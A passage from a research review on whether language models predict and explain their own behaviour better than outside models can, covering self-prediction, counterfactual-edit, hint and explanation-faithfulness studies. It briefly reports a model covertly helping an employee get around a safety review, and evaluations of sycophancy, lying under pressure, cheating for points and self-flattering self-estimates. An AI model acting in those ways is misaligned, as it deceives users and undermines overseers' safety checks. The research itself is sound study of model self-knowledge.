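The other was the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, which does not depend on how either model responds to prompts.

### Results on grammar

The grammar test started with 1,048 sentence pairs, 670 from BLiMP, a standard set of grammar tests, and 378 from studies of examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The main analysis kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed, because pairs that every model judges alike cannot show differences between models.

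Every model chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance under both methods, so the models evidently understood the questions. But the two methods often led to different choices, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even within a single model, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25.

A model's prompted answers predicted its own direct preferences no better than they predicted those of its seed variants, its instruction-trained or base counterpart, or other members of its family. The predictions were significantly worse only for unrelated models, and by just 0.03. Song and colleagues found no same-model effect after controlling for measured similarity.

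### Results on word prediction

Judging grammar might require unusually sophisticated introspection, so Song and colleagues repeated the test on the simplest thing a language model does, choosing the next word. Each item gave the start of a sentence and two possible endings of similar frequency. For "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing", the options were "marriage" and "fielder".

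Two of the four sets of 1,000 items used real sentences, from Wikipedia and from news published after most of the models' training data ended. These items have a right answer, which all good models will tend to choose, so a same-model effect is hard to detect. The other two sets used nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where neither ending is correct and models have more room to differ.

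The table shows the fitted effects for all five analyses. The last two columns compare other models with the target itself at equal similarity, so those numbers should be negative if the target has privileged access.

| Items | Effect of similarity | Seed variant, relative to the target itself | Unrelated model, relative to the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.10 | +0.004 | +0.050 |
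| Wikipedia | 0.40 | +0.012 | +0.048 |
| News | 0.83 | +0.013 | +0.070 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.49 | +0.012 | +0.079 |
| Random words | 0.56 | +0.020 | +0.089 |

Similarity had a significant effect on every set. None of the figures for seed variants differs significantly from zero. Those for unrelated models are significantly positive, probably because the correlation does not rise in a perfectly straight line with similarity. They do not show that an unrelated model predicts the target better than the target predicts itself. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, Song and colleagues again found no significant same-model effect.

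The sharpest comparison involves OLMo 2, the only family in the study with seed variants. At both 7 and 13 billion parameters, it had three versions trained on the same data in different orders, plus a final model with averaged weights. Across all the sets of items, being the same model changed the correlation by between −0.011 and +0.008, and none of these changes was significant. The correlations themselves ranged from about 0.14 to 0.40, so any advantage was tiny in comparison.

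### How much the null result covers

Song and colleagues tested models without training them to predict themselves, while the evidence for privileged access comes mostly from models that had this training. Binder and colleagues' models also did little better than the most-common-answer baseline before the training. Both groups could be right if fine-tuning teaches a model to use access that it does not otherwise use. Song and colleagues name fine-tuning as one possible reason for the difference and accept that larger, closed models might give a positive result.

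The questions also differed. Binder and colleagues always asked what the model itself would do. Song and colleagues used eight grammar prompts, and only three asked what the model would produce. The other five asked about English, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and a model can answer those from general knowledge of grammar without using its own probabilities. Averaging over all eight could hide an effect that exists only for questions about the model. This objection is weaker for the nonsense and random-word items, where a model has little general knowledge to use, but only two of the six prompts in that experiment asked what the model would produce.

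The low correlations can support either side. If a model's answers barely track its own probabilities, a same-model effect would be hard to detect. But a model with ready access to its own probabilities should have produced higher correlations.

Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity beyond giving both models the same training examples. Because the earlier experiment did not include a near-identical outsider, its average advantage of about 15 points cannot be divided between resemblance and access. Repeating it with seed variants as the outsiders would help. If a seed variant trained on the same examples predicted the target's behavior as well as the target did, access would explain little of the advantage.

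Some proponents of the resemblance view consider the question open. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, a later paper by Song, Hu, Mahowald and Lederman, found no self-access in its experiments on temperature, but still cites Binder and colleagues as evidence of self-access in larger, fine-tuned models.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, and attributes this to a model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. A close relative would share most of those abstractions, so on this reading resemblance and access are partly the same thing. There is a separate dispute over whether running one's own weights should count as access, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that it does.

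### Siblings as the outsider

Li and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment by training several relatives of Llama 3.1 8B to explain its internal features. Besides the two scores on which Llama 3 8B tied with the target's own copy, they tested explanations of how the target's internal states differ between two related inputs. Llama 3 8B scored 32.4, the copy 32.0, the instruction-trained version 29.9 and Qwen3-8B 12.3. We would expect this gradual pattern if the advantage comes from resemblance. But the task was to describe internal states, which the researchers gave to every explainer. A related model that can interpret the target's states may still be unable to predict the target's behavior without them.

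On the two tasks about the target's output, Li and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama, which are unrelated. The gap between unrelated models can also vary a good deal. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Qwen predicted its own responses to the removal of a hint with 83.4 percent accuracy and Llama predicted Qwen's with 58.1 percent, a gap of 25.3 points. Another version of the paper reports a gap of 48.1 points.

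In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did use a sibling on the hint task, meaning a model with the same architecture and starting weights as the target. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that described the original Qwen's behavior, while a second training objective kept its answers close to the original's. This model, the target, predicted its own behavior correctly about 88 percent of the time. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen in the same way on the target's behavior. This sibling predicted the target correctly only 78.5 percent of the time.

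A gap of about 9.5 points between such closely related models looks like the same-model effect that Song and colleagues failed to find. Guo and colleagues conclude that the target has a specific advantage at explaining its own current behavior. However, the sibling may not have behaved exactly like the target. During the target's training, its answers with and without the hint both matched the original Qwen's on only about 86 percent of questions, despite a training objective that pushed them to match. If the sibling differed from the target by a similar amount, the two would disagree on about 14 percent of questions. If the sibling predicted the target's answers by answering for itself, it would get many of those questions wrong, which could account for the whole gap.

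Two other results suggest that the models were predicting their own behavior. The sibling was trained on examples of the target's behavior, but its predictions matched its own behavior better than the target's. Similarly, the target was trained on examples of the original Qwen's behavior, but where its behavior had moved away from the original's, its predictions followed its own behavior 79 percent of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that a trained model draws on its own computation to make predictions, and not only on habits learned from examples. It does not show that a sibling with identical behavior would do worse. To find out, the researchers would have to measure how often the sibling and the target agree and fit the gap against that figure.

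### When resemblance hides an advantage

Resemblance can also hide a real advantage, because the target has little room to outperform an outsider that agrees with it on most questions. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict if a target's answer is right. Every model predicted every other, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, which have the same number of layers and internal width. The models showed no consistent advantage in predicting themselves, with or without fine-tuning.

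*Masked by Consensus* explains that models often succeed on the same questions, so a classifier that reads an outsider's internal states can use signs that the outsider will succeed to predict whether the target will. Among the three models it tested, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs agreed on which questions they got right about 80 percent of the time for factual questions and 75 percent for mathematics. The target's own states gave no consistent advantage on all questions combined. When only one of the two models was right, they gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, across all three models and all three factual datasets, but none on mathematics.

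The researchers suggest that the factual advantage reflects the particular facts each model has memorized. The target's states contain this information and the outsider's do not, so it counts as privileged knowledge in their sense. But the questions on which two models differ are also the ones on which they resemble each other least, so a gap on those questions would also be expected if the advantage came from resemblance. The three models come from different families, so the study cannot show whether a model from the same family with nearly the same memories would have closed the gap.

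Mayne and colleagues tested swapped explanations, but none came from a sibling of the target model, so their test has the same gap.

Resemblance does not always produce an advantage either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how prompt edits would change their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's changes as accurately as the other predicted its own. If the models had relied on what they would do themselves, they should have predicted each other less accurately, unless they happen to respond to edits in much the same way. The result suggests that the training examples gave both models enough information to predict each model's behavior.

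## The case that an informed outsider predicts just as well

People who ask a model how it would answer a changed prompt usually want to know what in the original prompt caused its behavior. For example, when one model helped an employee covertly get around a safety review, Karvonen and colleagues traced this to a line in its instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". Several studies find that on questions of this kind, an outsider predicts the model's behavior as well as the model does if the outsider has read the same conversation or trained on the same examples of that behavior.

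Researchers who hold this view can accept that GPT-4o can learn to predict the second letter of its own next word better than Llama can. They can treat such details as a special case and say that most causes of behavior show up in evidence anyone can read. Their view differs from the resemblance view, which holds that an outsider predicts less well the more its behavior differs from the target's. If the shared evidence is sufficient, an outsider that behaves quite differently should still predict just as well.

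### Finding causes without planting them

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that results from hint tests, in which researchers plant the cause themselves, carry over to other behavior. They cite a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They therefore built CHIVE, a pipeline that looks for odd behavior that nobody planted and then works out its cause:

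1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers sample 30 responses to each prompt.
2. An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behavior is. If the behavior is odd enough and occurs in at least 30 percent of responses, the investigator writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response. This question then stays fixed.
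3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses, and compares how often the behavior occurs before and after. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments, some to confirm a suspected cause and others to rule out alternatives.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the investigations that score well.

An investigation costs one or two dollars, so large datasets are affordable. The researchers paid about $26,000 for the 28,330 investigations used to build one of their training sets.

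Gemma's misreading of a piece of code shows what an investigation can reveal. The code defines a function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second number. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The investigator tried these edits, among others:

| Edit to the prompt | Share of responses with the error |
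|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the two numbers do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma traced the arithmetic correctly, step by step, then contradicted it in its summary. The two names together suggested a range, which outweighed the arithmetic. The surrounding code made no difference, and even a comment that spelled out the correct reading helped only a little.

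### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims, of which at most two are true. Each claim describes the behavior, gives its rate on the original prompt, and states that one specific edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. A model that has not seen the result writes the description of the edit, so the wording cannot reveal the answer. The simulator reads the target's conversation and judges whether the claim is true.

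True claims are about edits that passed the 50-point threshold, and false claims are about edits that stayed within 15 points. The researchers leave out edits that fall in between. Renaming both parameters moved Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so a claim about that edit is true. Removing the surrounding code moved it by about 6 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each describes an edit that the investigator thought worth testing.

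The researchers first measured how well outsiders predict with no training on the target. Three strong models read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim about Gemma was true. The score is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793.

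Karvonen and colleagues then gave the same outsiders three tools that describe Gemma's internal states in words. None raised any outsider's score, and one lowered Gemini's to 0.654. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool did not help either. With one tool, the descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the claims where it did. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the internal states lack this information or the tools fail to bring it out. If the tools are at fault, the target could still use information that they miss, so the result does not rule out privileged access.

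### Training a model on its own claims

To test whether the target could do better, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behavior, half of them true. They also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on 40,368 claims from its investigations of itself.

Both models improved a good deal, including on conversations from a source they had not trained on. On every set of new claims, they scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations. They also improved at predicting the effects of hints, which their training had not targeted. In one test, the hint was a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and in the other it was a suggested answer to an exam question. The table gives the share of correct predictions about whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, calculated from the error rates Karvonen and colleagues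 report. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Target | Hint | Target before training | Target after training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Suggested exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.8 did better than the trained target in three of the four comparisons. On the exam questions, it had an extra advantage that didn't depend on information about the target. When a hint suggests the right answer, the target would often have given that answer anyway, so a simulator that can work out the right answer can predict that the hint made no difference.

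These comparisons show that a strong outsider can match a model trained to predict itself. They cannot show whether the model has privileged access, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than Qwen3-8B, and its general ability could make up for a real advantage Qwen3-8B has in predicting itself. Testing this would require an outsider of similar ability with the same training.

### The test for privileged access

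Karvonen and colleagues ran the two-way test by training copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on identical sets of 23,944 claims, one set about each model. They then tested the trained copies on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

Neither target predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained models came close to Opus 4.8 or matched it.

A difference in ability between Qwen and Llama cannot explain this result. Each model's gap is its accuracy at predicting itself minus the other model's accuracy at predicting it. The stronger model's ability raises its own gap and lowers the weaker model's, so if each model also had a bonus for predicting itself, at least one gap would be as large as that bonus. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself, so the bonus must be close to zero, at least for these two models on this task.

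### The conflict with an earlier result

Li and colleagues had found signs of privileged access with the same two models, on the task of predicting what would happen if a hint were removed. Karvonen and colleagues are uncertain why the results differ and offer two possible explanations.

One argument is that a model's advantage in predicting itself is fragile and varies with the model and the task. Binder and colleagues found privileged access on other tasks, but no advantage when GPT-4o and Llama 70B predicted whether an opinion in the prompt would sway them.

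The other explanation is that privileged access takes more data to appear when the task is varied. On this account, a model can use private information only after it has learned the target's general habits. Hints are all alike, so the habits are quick to learn. Real conversations vary much more, so both models may still have been learning the habits after about 24,000 examples.

If this is right, the target should pull ahead as the number of examples grows. The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since Llama needed far fewer examples than Qwen when Li and colleagues trained models to describe Llama's internal features. Describing a feature is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit, so this result doesn't rule out a late advantage, but it doesn't support one.

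The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. The advantage on hints appeared in only one direction, and Llama was too weak a predictor to make it convincing. The tasks also differed, since Li and colleagues' simulators had to name the target's new answer, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' simulators only had to say whether the behavior would change. Models have predicted themselves best on details like which letter they would choose. It may be easier to judge from the conversation whether an edit matters.

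### Explanations that mislead strong readers

A yes-or-no prediction is useful only if someone has thought of the right edit to ask about, so Karvonen and colleagues also trained both Qwen models to explain their behavior in their own words, including the causes and the experiments that would confirm them. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B up to Opus 4.8, then judged claims with and without the target's explanation.

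Explanations from the untrained models did not help any simulator. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but lowered the scores of the strongest. The trained models confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. Weak simulators still gain from such explanations because they can't work out much from the conversation alone. Strong simulators already predict well, so a wrong explanation can lead them to change a correct prediction.

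In the hint tests, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82 percent of the cases where it had not. It had learned to cite the hint without learning when the hint mattered. Opus 4.8, when asked to explain the same verdicts, attributed all of them to the opinion. Only the 397B model did better than chance, with corresponding rates of 61 and 31 percent.

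Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations help simulators, but the models being predicted were classifying short, structured case descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and odd behavior in open-ended conversations, and they suggest that the different tasks explain why the two results differ.

### A broader benchmark

Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using different questions. Their benchmark has nine kinds of task. Some involve predicting whether an edit would change the model's answer, or how likely it is to do so. In others, the model predicts its full output or writes an edit that would change its answer. The test questions come from datasets on mathematics, coding, safety and social bias.

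Strong models make simple mistakes on these tasks. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a function that returns the largest item in a list, and two of its five solutions used a loop. When they added an instruction to introduce three variables named for_, while_ and range_, all five solutions used a loop. Opus had predicted that the instruction would make no difference, reasoning that the names did not require a loop. In another task, it gave a 92 percent probability that its code would call one of a list of standard functions, but only one solution in five did.

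On a skill scale where 0 matches a constant guess and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.108 across the nine tasks before training, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.080 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged −0.007. Zeng and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct predictions on examples from about 100 other datasets. After training on all the tasks together, the models averaged 0.120, 0.127 and 0.092, respectively.

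Zeng and colleagues tested whether predicting counterfactual behavior depends on self-knowledge. They trained models to estimate how likely an edit is to change a target model's answer, then had the models predict each other. Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself, so they conclude that general ability matters at least as much as being the target. They also warn that this pair is hard to interpret alone, because Llama was much weaker from the start.

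One pair did show an advantage in both directions:

| | Target: Qwen3-8B | Target: GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| Simulator: GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

The two-way formula gives:

advantage = ½ × [(0.129 − 0.067) + (0.125 − 0.085)] = ½ × (0.062 + 0.040) = 0.051

This is small on a scale with a maximum of 1, but it is about 40 percent of the skill either model showed when predicting itself.

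It is less clear what the models had an advantage at. Zeng and colleagues label the figures as skill at estimating how likely an edit is to change the answer, but 0.129 and 0.125 are the two models' averages over all nine tasks after training on that one. On that task alone, Qwen scored −0.025 and GPT-OSS scored 0.006, no better than the constant guess. If the other two figures are also averages, the advantage covers the whole benchmark. Most of that average comes from two tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit that changes the answer. A model can predict the target's output well by simply answering the prompt, and the target will naturally answer most like itself. The advantage could therefore come from resemblance, so the figures do not show that either model knows better than an outsider what would change its answer.

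Zeng and colleagues also tested the models that Li and colleagues had trained on hints. These models had skills of −0.385 and −0.377 at predicting their full output, far worse than the constant guess. The training did not carry over to this broader task, but that may be weak evidence about self-knowledge. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained in a similar way, on a fixed set of correct answers, often produced gibberish when the form of the question changed.

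### Predicting habits from a record

Blandfort and Pawar gave an outsider a different kind of evidence, a record of the target's past behavior. Their nine evaluations cover sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure, cheating for points and other behavior. Each has many conditions, such as the school subjects in the sycophancy test. A high correlation between predicted and actual rates means the outsider can tell in which conditions the behavior is more common.

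They tested six small and medium-sized models and three of the strongest available in mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). None of the models was trained to predict its own behavior for these results.

| Prediction | Correlation with the target's behavior |
|---|---|
| Target, from its own record | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from the same record | 0.28 |
| Target, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
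| Target, from the same questions, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predict about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model that was never a target, made better use of the target's record than the target did, by about 0.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). This supports the claim that an outsider does at least as well, but it is weak evidence that an outsider does better. In the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to develop their methods, the target did better, with 0.27 against 0.23 for the outsider. Sonnet 4 may also simply be better at reading records.

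A further test avoids that problem by comparing how well the same model predicts itself and other models. Six models each read the records of all six and predicted how every model would behave in other conditions. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. If models had private knowledge to add to the record, they should have done better with their own.

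Models predicted their own behavior slightly worse when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, although the difference of 0.03 could be due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25) as with its own (0.27).

They conclude that models mostly describe what AI assistants in general do. Asking about the model itself had only one consistent effect, a bias in the model's favor. On behaviors where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. An outsider has no such reason to favor the target.

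Two of their results point the other way. After they removed what the average behavior of other models could predict, the target's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behavior (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the discrimination and sycophancy tests. It may reflect some self-knowledge, but any other information missing from the average would have the same effect.

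The other result came from showing models exam questions and asking them to predict another, named model's accuracy. In the development data, their predictions matched their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). The models seem to have worked on each question as they read it, and their own success or failure then shaped their predictions about the other model. Blandfort and Pawar count this as privileged information of a kind, although the model does not know that it is reporting on itself. The models' related advantage at predicting their own accuracy almost vanished in the final test data.

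### Why an advantage might stop at single replies

These findings are puzzling because the models that Binder and colleagues trained did predict themselves better than others could. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that training with four models, using 30,000 examples for each, and then tested the models on both single replies and their habits.

| Model | Predicting a detail of its next reply | Predicting its rates from a description |
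|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models became much better at predicting a detail of their next reply, such as its second word, but hardly any better at predicting how often they would behave in a certain way, so learning the first skill evidently does not teach a model the second.

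Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. One forward pass can hold what a model needs to describe its next reply, but not how often it gives in to users across many conversations. That rate results from the weights as a whole, and the model would have to run many conversations to observe it.

The same reasoning may apply to Karvonen and colleagues' claims. To judge by self-simulation whether renaming two parameters would stop an error, Gemma would have to construct the edited prompt from a description, work through an explanation several sentences long, and estimate how often it goes wrong. A model computes in one pass the probabilities that determine how often the second letter of its reply is "a", but not those that determine how often a long explanation ends in a mistake. If the same reasoning does apply, the target and an outsider both have to infer the answer from what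 they have read, and neither should have an advantage.

### How far the null results reach

Larger models might have access that small ones lack. The two-way test by Karvonen and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters, while the clearest advantages in Binder and colleagues' work came from GPT-4o and Llama 70B. But the null result on inserted opinions came from those same two large models. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the strongest models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the small ones. The difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the data do not rule out a modest improvement. Small models can also show an advantage, as Qwen3-8B did over a closely related model on hints.

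*Noisy labels.* Karvonen and colleagues measured rates from only 10 responses for their training data and 30 for their tests, so some claims carry the wrong label. Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong, at random, and that one simulator is really d points more accurate than another. The measured gap is then:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × d

About 10 percent of the claims failed to reproduce when an agent repeated the same edit, and the researchers removed these from the main test set. Even if 10 percent of the remaining labels were wrong, a real gap of 10 points would still show up as 8. Noise of this size could hide a small advantage, but not one as large as the 13 to 17 points between GPT-4o and Llama. Noise in the training data is harder to assess, because it could slow learning of a faint private signal more than learning of general habits.

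A related worry is that training a model to predict its own behavior also changes that behavior, so the labels collected before training no longer match it. Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged, but this did not improve its predictions of the effects of edits.

*Tasks that general knowledge can solve.* A model's private knowledge can add little on a test if a good reader can work out the answer from the conversation. This is the most serious objection to Karvonen and colleagues' result, because they kept only claims with a concrete cause. They dropped vague ones, such as the claim that a minor edit changes a story's main character from Sarah to Anna. The target model might be expected to know more than a reader about such arbitrary details. For Gemma, this filtering reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294.

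With the dropped claims included, the trained models scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8, by 0.015 for Qwen3-8B and 0.033 for the 397B model. On the vaguest claims about Qwen3-8B, the trained model scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822. The trained models might have privileged access, or they might have learned the target's arbitrary habits from their training examples, which Opus never saw. The two-way test used the selected claims, so it cannot distinguish these explanations, but rerunning it on the dropped claims would.

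Blandfort and Pawar checked for this problem by estimating how much of the behavior in each evaluation is specific to a model. The share was only about 4 percent for accuracy on exam questions, where all the models find the same subjects hard, so a null result there means little. It was much larger for the discrimination test, but the target still had no advantage in predicting its own behavior. It scored 0.26, the same as when it answered about AI agents in general, and the average of other models' answers scored 0.29. The share was also high, up to 97 percent, for agents handling customer requests under a company's rules, but in those tests the simulator saw only the start of a long interaction, which would make prediction hard for anyone.

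*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, states the privileged access hypothesis with the condition that a model can reach its internal information "under appropriate elicitation". No single null result can refute this version, because another way of asking might have worked. However, the null results cover many methods, including direct questions, forced choices, supervised training and reinforcement learning. A defender of the hypothesis could still answer them by naming a method in advance and showing that, with it, the target predicts the effects of edits better than an equally trained outsider.

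## Whether a model's own explanation is more informative than another model's

Most of the experiments so far varied the predictor, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., ICML 2026) varies the explainer. A panel of models predicts the target's answers after reading either the target's own explanation or another model's. If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, its explanation might convey some of that information to a reader.

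The target model's own explanations helped more than another model's, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to themselves. But the advantage is small, and the study's design doesn't show where it comes from.

### Questions drawn from real records

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint when the model follows it. Recent models rarely follow such hints, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues instead start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do on similar inputs.

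The study used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. In six, the target reads a short record and predicts, depending on the dataset, whether a patient has heart disease, whether a woman has diabetes, whether a breast cancer came back, whether an employee will soon quit, whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, or whether a bank customer signed up for a savings product. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the target decides which group of people a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill.

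To find counterfactuals, the researchers sorted numbers such as age into bands and looked for neighbors, meaning other records in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They kept a record only if it had enough neighbors with a mix of true outcomes. Using real records avoids the impossible cases that automatic editing can produce. When the researchers applied an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40.

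Using counterfactual questions close to the original also keeps the test on the model's reasoning. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the problem with more distant questions using an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model reasons that a hummingbird outweighs a pea. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader needs to know how heavy the model believes a dollar bill is, and the explanation doesn't cover that.

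The 18 targets came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each target gave a verdict, an explanation and a list of the most important factors, with the verdict randomly placed before or after the explanation. The simulators were GPT-OSS-20B and four of the targets: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The simulators' prompt presented the target as a human analyst or doctor and told them to follow that person's reasoning even where they disagreed with it.

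### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues score explanations by their normalized gain, the share of the largest possible improvement in the panel's accuracy that the explanations achieve. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is:

normalized gain = (81.38 − 74.00) / (100 − 74.00) ≈ 28.4%

On balance, the explanations therefore removed a little over a quarter of the panel's errors. A gain of 0 would mean they didn't help, and a negative gain would mean they led the panel to make more errors.

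| Target | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

All 18 targets had a positive gain, and the first and third rows of the table give the lowest and highest gains. The gain rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family, but the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no such trend.

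How much explanations help depends more on the topic than on the model. Averaged over targets, the normalized gain was 42.8 percent on diabetes and 6.0 percent on Moral Machines, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse (the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4 percent). In a side experiment with questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4 percent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Explanations seem to help most when the verdict depends on weighing a few recorded facts.

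### Swapping the explanation

Any sensible commentary on a case might help a reader predict the target's behavior, so a positive gain does not show that the target has special information about itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same verdict on the original question. The simulators then predicted the behavior of the same target. The main comparison used the top three models from each family. The table gives normalized gains.

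| Target family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Uplift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

The uplift was positive for every family, even though some of the other explaining models were stronger than the targets they replaced. It was largest on breast cancer (4.6 points), heart disease and income (4.0 points each), and smallest on Moral Machines (0.9 points). Models whose explanations helped more in general tended to have a larger uplift.

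Mayne and colleagues also varied how much hidden reasoning two of the models did before answering. In this experiment, they swapped explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Reasoning setting | Uplift, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Uplift, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.4 | +8.9 |
| Low | +6.5 | +4.7 |
| Medium | +4.9 | +6.6 |
| High | +6.4 | +5.7 |

More reasoning did not consistently increase the uplift. The largest uplift, for GPT-5.2 with no reasoning, is also the least certain, with an interval from 4.5 to 13.2.

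### An honest explanation of a different rule

Mayne and colleagues illustrate the effect with a case from the employee dataset. A married woman between 31 and 40 has a bachelor's degree, a low-paid entry-level sales job, and at most two years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 gave her very short tenure as the strongest reason, while Sonnet pointed to her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education.

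In the counterfactual, she has a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted "stay" when they read GPT-5.2's explanation and "leave" when they read Sonnet's. Each explanation therefore led them to the right answer about the model that wrote it and the wrong answer about the other model.

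The example also shows why the inference to privileged access fails. Sonnet explained its own verdict, apparently correctly, and that verdict happened to match GPT-5.2's on the original question. Two models can agree on one case while following different rules that give different answers on nearby cases. An accurate explanation of one model's rule will then mislead a reader who uses it to predict the other model, whether or not either model has special access to itself.

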